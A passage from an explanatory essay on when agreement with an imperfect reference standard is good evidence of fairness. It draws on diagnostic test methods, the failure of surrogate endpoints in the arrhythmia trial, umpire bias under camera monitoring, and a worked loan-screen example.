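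Discrepant resolution is still used, although experts typically don't recommend it because its estimates are biased, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* describes a British trial of two rapid covid tests in which researchers gathered extra evidence, such as antibody results and hospital records, only for people whose rapid test disagreed with the laboratory test. They also separately adjusted for the laboratory test's errors, using a statistical method that does not depend on re-testing.

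### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Sometimes no better test exists. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter proposed a way to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests from their results alone. Their method is a latent class model, which treats each person's true condition as an unobserved (latent) variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of results.

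The method requires two populations in which the illness is not equally common. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula. If a share p of a population is ill, the probability that both tests are positive is

Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

The first term covers ill animals or people that both tests detect, and the second covers healthy ones that both tests wrongly flag. For the perfect test and the reference in the first example, the formula gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0 × 0.9 = 0.08, or 80 people in 1,000. Similar formulas give the probabilities of the other three combinations of results.

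One population is not enough. The four combinations of test results must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent facts, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of the population that is ill. A second population adds three facts but only one unknown, its own share of ill people, as long as the tests are equally accurate in both populations. That makes six facts and six unknowns, just enough to solve the equations.

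The model also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, another study of tests for cattle, explains that under this assumption, once it is known whether an animal is infected, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other.

This assumption often isn't true. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all miss mild cases. Ignoring this dependence between tests can bias the estimates.

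A latent class model can fail badly with the copying test. Suppose researchers apply the copying test and the reference to the original 1,000 people and to another 1,000, half of whom are ill. Both tests will be positive for the same 125 people in the first group and the same 425 in the second. The model can fit these results perfectly by assuming that neither test ever makes a mistake and that 12.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second are ill, and nothing in the results would show that this is wrong.

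Some newer models allow for shared errors, but researchers should ideally specify in advance which tests share them, based on how the tests work. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy, so it recommends reporting results from several models.

Both assumptions are a problem for a hiring company. A screen trained on the panel's verdicts will share many of the panel's mistakes. The company also shouldn't use groups A and B as the two populations, because the panel accepted all the qualified people in group A and only 60% of those in group B. Assuming the panel was equally accurate in both would rule out label bias from the start. The company would need a second assessment that doesn't rely on the panel, and something like two regions where the panel treats group B equally badly but different shares of group B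 are qualified.

### The arrhythmia trial

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

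The best-known failure involves heart attack survivors, who often have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these irregular rhythms, or arrhythmias, are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA approved the drugs for patients with severe or life-threatening arrhythmias. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

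The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave the patients the drugs to find out whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients went on to the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired response on the surrogate.

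*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of 10 months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common among patients on the drugs. The organisers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Fleming and DeMets add that later results showed an increased risk of death with moricizine too.

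*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reported that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients taking encainide or flecainide had shown no sign of such a serious danger. That isn't very surprising, because some people with heart disease die whatever treatment they get, and without a placebo group it would be hard to notice that the drugs had added about five deaths per 100 patients.

The trial studied only a particular kind of patient, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions. But the trial clearly showed that, in the patients it did study, measuring the suppression of extra beats was not a safe substitute for measuring survival.

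### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a measurement must do to count as a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition for this is

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time t. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also carry some information about that risk:

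λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

If the main condition holds, a treatment can affect an outcome such as survival only if it also affects the surrogate.

The arrhythmia drugs failed this test. They reduced extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats normally have a lower risk of death. If the drugs had no other effect on the risk of death, patients taking them should have died less often.

Whether a measurement qualifies as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking lessons, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent the cancer directly.

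A surrogate that correctly predicts the benefit of one drug can be misleading for another. Regulators approved the diabetes drugs Jardiance and rosiglitazone because both lowered blood glucose. Jardiance later proved to reduce deaths from heart disease, according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Rosiglitazone did not improve cardiovascular risk and was associated with more hospital admissions for heart failure, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

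Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measurements would meet his condition. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the condition is hard to verify and is equivalent to his definition only when the endpoints have two possible values. To check it, researchers need the data on the true outcome that they hoped to do without. The condition may still help rule out bad surrogates, because researchers who apply it have to ask how else a treatment could affect patients.

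### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called the general problem the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several formal criteria.

A stronger correlation doesn't necessarily help. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that a surrogate can point in the wrong direction even if it is perfectly correlated with the outcome within each treatment group. One of their examples concerns adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancerous. Suppose every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, and a drug has the following effects:

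| Per 1,000 people | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| People with adenomas | 400 | 200 |
| Share of those who develop cancer | 10% | 25% |
| People with cancer | 40 | 50 |

The drug halves the number of people with adenomas, but it mainly prevents harmless ones and slightly increases the number of dangerous ones. Researchers who counted only adenomas would recommend it. These numbers are invented, but Baker and Kramer mention a real trial with a similar pattern. Men who took finasteride had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade. Counting cancers therefore could not show whether finasteride increased or reduced deaths.

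Fleming and DeMets describe several other ways a surrogate can fail. The disease may harm patients through a process that the surrogate doesn't reflect, or the drug may have side effects unrelated to the disease. In an analysis they cite of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9% on average, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial of simvastatin, which lowered cholesterol more, total mortality fell by 30%.

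*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. If higher values are better for both measurements, they are roughly as follows:

- People with higher surrogate values have better outcomes, whichever treatment they receive.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upward, not just the average.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

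The adenoma drug breaks the last condition because 25% of treated people with adenomas develop cancer, compared with 10% of untreated people with adenomas. The condition is weaker than Prentice's in one useful way, since it allows a treatment to have benefits that the surrogate misses.

Researchers can check these conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome. Hsiao and colleagues point out that such a check applies to a new study without that outcome only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same. They propose measuring how much the relationship would have to change before the treatment became harmful on average. If a small change would be enough, the surrogate result is weak evidence. This is similar to asking how many labels would have to be wrong to change a conclusion about fairness.

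Another approach is to collect many past trials and check whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates usually predict well which patients will fare better, but less often which treatments will work. Likewise, even if screens that agree more closely with the panel tend to be fairer, vendors may raise agreement in ways that don't make a screen fairer, as in causal Goodhart.

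Here, Prentice's condition would require that once the company knows a screen's agreement score, learning how the vendor achieved it tells the company nothing more about how fair the screen is. A vendor could reach 95% agreement by assessing skills better or by memorising the audit set, so the score does not meet the condition.

### Where the comparison with fairness breaks down

The arithmetic of the diagnostic methods also works for fairness testing. The main difference is that doctors can eventually observe illness and death, and so find out whether a surrogate was misleading. The arrhythmia trial changed medical opinion because its organisers could count deaths, and nobody disputed who had died. An Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, won approval because it reduced plaque in the brain. Hsiao and colleagues report that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer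 withdrew the drug.

Fairness may have no later test that everyone accepts. The hiring company could employ some of the applicants the panel rejected, and their performance would be good evidence of whether the panel had overlooked capable people. But the supervisors who rated them might share the panel's prejudice, and someone who thinks hiring should also make up for past exclusion would not treat job performance as decisive. In the dispute over COMPAS, a perfect record of who reoffended would not have settled whether equal error rates matter more than equally predictive scores. It's hard to think of any later event that would show whether a chatbot's answer about abortion was neutral.

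The contrast isn't absolute. The FDA acknowledges that the opinion and practice of doctors, laboratories and regulators establish which method counts as a reference standard. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* notes that many conditions lack one, particularly in mental health, where tests often rely on self-reports. Mental health testing is probably the closest medical parallel to fairness.

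Researchers in that field can use latent class models, and evaluators could in principle do the same with several fairness tests. They might apply an expert review, a comparison of approval rates and an identity swap to many systems, then look for a hidden variable that explains the pattern of passes and failures. But the model would only identify what the tests had in common. That could be fairness or an assumption that all the tests' designers shared, whereas in cattle a later outbreak or a post-mortem might confirm that the hidden variable was infection.

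Some fairness questions are much more like ordinary medical ones. Most people agree that a programme for the sickest patients should select the sickest patients, so medical records were enough to show that the health-cost algorithm was biased.

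## When agreement is a sound measure of fairness

Baseball is a nearly ideal setting for an agreement score. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire is supposed to call it a strike, which helps the pitcher, if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. If it missed, the umpire is supposed to call it a ball, which helps the batter. Cameras can measure where the pitch went, and the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's race, so it is a good reference for checking whether umpires treat players equally.

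### Umpires with and without cameras

In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) studied 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008. About a third of major league parks then had QuesTec, a four-camera system that the league used to grade umpires. According to a summary from Southern Methodist University, where Sulaeman worked, the league considered an umpire substandard if more than 10% of his calls differed from QuesTec's.

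Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking Two New Looks at Umpires and Racial Bias* reports a study that compared how often umpires called strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity and for other pitchers. Umpires called strikes on 32.0% of the pitches they judged when the pitcher matched them and 31.5% when he didn't. After adjusting for the game situation and the individual players and umpires, the researchers found no statistically significant difference across all parks.

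They did find favouritism when they separated parks with cameras from those without. In parks without cameras, umpires were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike for a matching pitcher. Cameras lowered that figure by 1.07 points, so matching pitchers did slightly worse than others in monitored parks. The favouritism also disappeared in well-attended games and on pitches that could end the batter's turn, when more people were paying attention.

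QuesTec graded umpires on overall agreement, without regard to race, yet it seems to have changed how they treated players of different races. This is encouraging for agreement scores, because an umpire who always matches an accurate reference cannot favour anyone. But accuracy alone should have reduced the difference in treatment to about zero, and instead the difference reversed. Umpires may have overcorrected, or pitchers may have thrown differently in monitored parks.

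Some evidence suggests that pitchers did adapt. In parks without cameras, those who matched the umpire's race or ethnicity threw more often to the edges of the zone, where umpires have the most discretion. Those who expected bias threw more pitches over the middle of the plate, which are easier to hit. The bias directly affected less than one pitch per team per game, but Parsons and colleagues argue that its indirect effect made minority pitchers' statistics understate their ability. An evaluator who later used those statistics as an objective record of talent would have a biased reference.

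### Later analyses

In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* (2012), Tainsky, Mills and Winfree used data from 1997 to 2008 and found little evidence of bias once they accounted for differences between individual pitchers and umpires. Their results differ from those of Parsons and colleagues mostly because of a statistical choice, though the two teams also classified some people's race differently. Parsons and colleagues allowed each pitcher separate typical strike rates in monitored and unmonitored parks. With a single rate per pitcher, the effect of the cameras on favouritism is no longer significant. Either choice is defensible, since pitchers may have reacted to QuesTec in different ways.

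Small groups also make bias hard to detect. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers. A strike rate estimated from that many pitches has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, three times the size of the supposed bias.

Strike rates also can't show who is biased. SABR's *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* reports that white umpires called 0.59 percentage points more strikes for white pitchers than for Hispanic ones, while Hispanic umpires called only 0.11 points more. White umpires could be favouring white pitchers, Hispanic umpires could be favouring Hispanic pitchers, or both. Comparing each call with the measured location of the pitch could distinguish between these explanations. When Tainsky and colleagues used location data to map the strike zones that umpires called, the maps looked nearly identical for pitchers who matched the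 umpire's race or ethnicity and for those who didn't.

Snowdon's undergraduate thesis, *Would “Robot Umpires” Reduce Discrimination?* (2021), reached a different conclusion using data on more than three million pitches. It found that umpires favoured players of their own race, and that the effect did not diminish between 2008 and 2020, even though the league was tracking pitches in every park. Baseball Prospectus' *Moonshot A New Study Shows Umpire Discrimination Against Non White Players* objects that the thesis leaves out the catcher, who influences how umpires see a pitch.

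The evidence for racial bias among umpires is therefore mixed, and so is the evidence that monitoring removes it. But with camera data as the reference, researchers can debate the umpires' bias without also having to debate whether the reference is racially biased.

### Automated calls

South Korea's top baseball league has used a machine to call every pitch since 2024. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) found that calls matched the authors' reconstruction of the league's rule 91.6% of the time in 2023 and 98.6% afterwards. The change also removed two biases of the human umpires, who had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike on a borderline pitch when the batter was ahead in the count and had slightly favoured star batters.

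Major League Baseball chose a compromise for 2026 in which a human umpire makes each call, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge it and have it reviewed using cameras. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) counts 10,557 challenges in the regular season (4.35 per game), of which 5,686 succeeded.

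*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared umpires' original calls in 2026 with those of the previous 11 seasons. Umpires treated star batters and other batters more alike in 2026, but they still called a larger zone when the batter was ahead in the count. After the cameras overruled a call, umpires tended to adjust at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but the adjustment was no longer detectable at the start of their next game.

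### Conditions on the reference

Few evaluators have a reference standard as good as a camera. With a weaker one, agreement is good evidence of fairness only if eight conditions hold, at least approximately. Four of them concern the reference.

The reference's errors should not depend on a person's group. If they do, a system with the same bias will score better than a fair one. To test for this, the evaluator can have someone re-examine a random sample of the reference's decisions in each group, using a better method. If 60 randomly chosen rejections in a group contain no mistakes, then probably fewer than 5% of that group's rejections are mistaken. The errors should also be rare, because even a reference that is equally accurate in every group makes a perfect system look worse in groups where few people qualify.

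The system and the reference should not make the same errors, because shared errors count as agreement. Skilled catchers can make a pitch look like a strike by how they receive it. Cho and Lee found that some catchers were consistently good at this with human umpires, but the skill did not work on the machine. If the league had graded umpires against a second umpire standing behind the same catcher, the catcher might have fooled both.

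Shared errors can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, and the panel wrongly rejects 50 qualified people in each. A screen makes no mistakes in group A but copies the panel's decisions in group B. It agrees with the panel on 95% of group A and 100% of group B, so it seems to serve group B better, although it wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants in group B and none in group A.

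An evaluator can look for shared errors by asking what data the vendor trained the system on, and by giving both the system and the panel some cases with known answers. If each is wrong on 10% of these cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on only about 1%. Latent class models that assume independent errors can't replace this test.

The reference should also cover the cases that matter. In the challenge system, players decide which calls the cameras review, so the 54% success rate is not the umpires' error rate. Lee and colleagues found that players left many wrong calls unchallenged. Including too many easy cases can hide poor performance on difficult ones. Human umpires in Korea matched the rule on more than 90% of the pitches they judged, but most pitches are not close to the edge of the strike zone. An evaluator can avoid both problems by drawing cases at random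 from all real decisions, checking that each group is well represented, and reporting the difficult cases separately.

Finally, the reference has to include legitimate differences between groups. Korea's rule sets the top and bottom of the zone as fixed percentages of the batter's height, whereas human umpires had called a zone at roughly the same height above the ground for everyone. Compared with human umpires, the machine called strikes on a larger share of taller batters' high pitches, by 0.75 percentage points for each extra centimetre of height. This follows from fitting the zone to the batter, though someone who thought all batters should have the same zone would call it a new bias.

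To test this condition, the evaluator can list the traits that are allowed to affect a decision before seeing any scores, then compare the reference answers for pairs of cases. The answers should differ when a relevant trait differs and stay the same when only an irrelevant one does. Otherwise, a system may get a high score for treating people identically when it shouldn't.

### Conditions on scoring and use

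Evaluators should report agreement by group and by direction of error, because mistakes in opposite directions help different people. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for two types of pitch thrown within three inches of the edge of the strike zone.

| Umpires' mistakes near the edge | 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastballs outside the zone called strikes | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Fastballs inside the zone called balls | 15.3% | 15.4% |
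| Changeups outside the zone called strikes | 40.8% | 20.2% |
| Changeups inside the zone called balls | 13.3% | 18.1% |

The overall error rate for changeups fell from 26.9% to 19.2%. But the improvement came entirely from fewer mistakes that helped pitchers, while mistakes that hurt them became more common. Some of the change may be due to the league's new definition of the zone, since the table's error rates compare earlier umpires' calls with a zone they were not trying to call.

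Racial bias can also depend on the direction of the error. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) cites research by Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, who studied the basketball league's reports on its referees. They found that referees favoured players of their own race when wrongly failing to call fouls, but not when wrongly calling them. A single error rate could have hidden this difference. To meet the condition, an evaluator needs a table of wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections for each group, with margins of error.

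The system or its vendor must not be able to recognise or choose the scored cases. Umpires knew which baseball parks used QuesTec to monitor their calls. If Parsons and colleagues are right, a study of only those parks would have found a slight bias against pitchers of the umpire's own race or ethnicity, although umpires in most parks favoured them. An evaluator can test for this problem by scoring some ordinary decisions unannounced and comparing the results with the official audit. A large difference suggests that the official score describes only how the system behaves when it is observed.

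Selection on the score should be mild relative to how accurate the score is. The league's 10% limit is fairly mild because it is a pass mark, with no reward for being the very best. Even a pass mark needs enough data. At Korea's rate of about 167 called pitches per game, an umpire who disagreed with the cameras on 9% of pitches in the long run would exceed 10% in roughly a third of games by chance. Over 30 games combined, the probability that the umpire's overall rate would exceed 10% falls below 1%.

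A company choosing among many systems can score the winner again on new cases and against a better reference. If the winner's lead mostly disappears, the company selected too strongly on the original score. Keeping a new system close to one the company already trusts also limits the damage from selecting too strongly, as long as the score is a reasonable guide to how well the trusted system performs.

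Someone also has to examine the disagreements and be able to correct the reference when it is wrong. Otherwise, a system that is better than its reference will lose points whenever it is right and the reference is wrong. Korea's league changed its standard after one season, lowering the strike zone by 0.6% of the batter's height. Evaluators can record whether the system or the reference was right in each disagreement, and re-examine some cases where the two agreed. If reviewers nearly always side with the reference, evaluators should check whether the reviewers are judging independently.

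### A loan screen and an expert panel

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on small loans. A panel of experienced lenders judges 1,000 applications from each of two groups, using written criteria for who can afford to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Panel approves | 600 | 400 |
| Panel approves, screen rejects | 30 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Panel rejects, screen approves | 20 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
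| Agreement | 95% | 95% |

If all eight conditions hold, the bank can conclude that the screen is fair under the written criteria. Creditworthy people in both groups have about a 95% chance of approval. The screen still approves 59% of group A and 41% of group B, so someone who thinks fairness requires equal approval rates would not consider it fair.

If a condition fails, the bank may be able to draw only a weaker conclusion. Relative fairness here means that the screen doesn't shift approvals from one group to the other compared with the panel. Consistency means only that the screen matched the panel on the scored applications. The table shows what the bank can still conclude when one condition fails and the others hold.

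| Failed condition | Example | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Errors don't depend on group | Panel overlooks good applicants in group B | Relative fairness |
| Errors aren't shared | Vendor trained the screen on the panel's past verdicts | Relative fairness |
| Important cases covered | Panel saw nobody with a short credit history | Full fairness, but only for people with longer histories |
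| Legitimate differences included | Criteria treat seasonal workers' winter pay as their usual income | Relative fairness |
| Results by group and direction | Bank sees only the 95% | Consistency |
| Cases not recognised or chosen | Vendor had the applications in advance | Consistency |
| Mild selection | Bank chose the best of 200 screens | Consistency, probably below 95% |
| Disagreements examined | Nobody checks who was right | Relative fairness |

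Suppose the panel wrongly rejected 100 creditworthy people in group B and made no other mistakes. Group B then has 500 creditworthy applicants. The screen approves the 380 whom the panel also accepted, and possibly some or all of the 30 whom only the screen accepted. It therefore rejects between 18% and 24% of creditworthy people in group B, compared with 5% in group A.

The bank can't call that fair, but it can say that the screen is no harsher on group B than the panel was. The screen approves ten more people than the panel in group B and ten fewer in group A, a difference too small to count as a relative bias under differential parity. Among creditworthy people, the two groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points under the panel and by between 13 and 19 under the screen.

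Poor coverage can do as much harm. Suppose the panel saw nobody with a short credit history, and that 25 such people in group A and 150 in group B are creditworthy. If the screen rejects them all, it approves 91% of all creditworthy people in group A but only 69% in group B. The results in the first table would still be correct for the people the panel saw.

Reporting agreement for each group without separating extra approvals from extra rejections isn't enough either. Suppose all 50 disagreements in group A were extra approvals and all 50 in group B were extra rejections. The screen would still agree with the panel on 95% of each group, but it would reject 12.5% of the people the panel approved in group B and none in group A. This is the easiest failure to fix, because the bank already has the data.

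The effect of selection is harder to see in the results. If 200 screens each agreed with the panel 93.5% of the time in the long run, the best of them would, by luck, agree with it on about 95% of these 2,000 applications.

When several conditions fail, the bank can draw only the weakest of the conclusions that remain. If the panel was prejudiced and the vendor also had the applications in advance, even relative fairness is unproven.

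### Whether any reference can be neutral

A critic could object that the conditions assume there is a right answer, because they refer to the reference's errors. When people disagree about what fairness requires, nobody can say which decisions are errors without taking a side. Whoever wrote the bank's criteria had to decide whether a lender should make allowances for past exclusion. A high score shows that the screen follows that decision, whether or not the decision was neutral.

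Even the strike zone partly supports this objection. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed league executives and fans about the automated system. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees, but it also makes the umpire the final judge. Umpires have never called exactly the zone it defines, and when the league tested automated zones closer to the written rule, players found the calls unfamiliar. After seven years of experiments, the league settled on a flat rectangle from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height.

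Fans praised the camera system for making "correct" calls, although its zone isn't the one in the rulebook. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. If so, agreement with the cameras shows that an umpire follows the league's decision about the zone. Any such decision favours somebody. The Korean zone, for example, favoured pitchers who faced tall batters.

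One reply is that a reference can be justified by how people chose it, even if its effects are not neutral. The league announced its zone before the season, applies it to both teams, and didn't design it to help either. People who would have preferred a different zone can still accept that the competition is fair. Similarly, a bank could publish its criteria, consult both groups before testing any screens, and let rejected applicants challenge the panel's verdicts.

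Another reply is based on broad approval. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred the challenge system, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. Fans ranked the options in the same order. The survey covered how to use the technology, not where the zone should be, so its results support the procedure more than the zone. A majority can also approve of a rule that is bad for a minority, so equal approval requires support from each side separately.

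Both replies work better in baseball than in lending. Every team both pitches and bats, so a zone that hurts a team's batters helps its pitchers. Applicants in group B never switch to group A, so if the criteria work against them, they get no offsetting benefit. They therefore have more reason than a baseball team to want a say in setting the reference, and less reason to be satisfied with the bank applying it consistently.

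These replies can justify using a reference without making it neutral in any deeper sense. A critic who thinks lenders should make up for past exclusion could still reject the panel's verdicts. The bank could ask a second panel to apply the critic's criteria to the same applications and publish both sets of results. If the screen treats the groups equally well under both standards, the bank can defend it without settling the dispute. If it does so under only one, people can at least see which disagreement about values determines whether the screen counts as fair.
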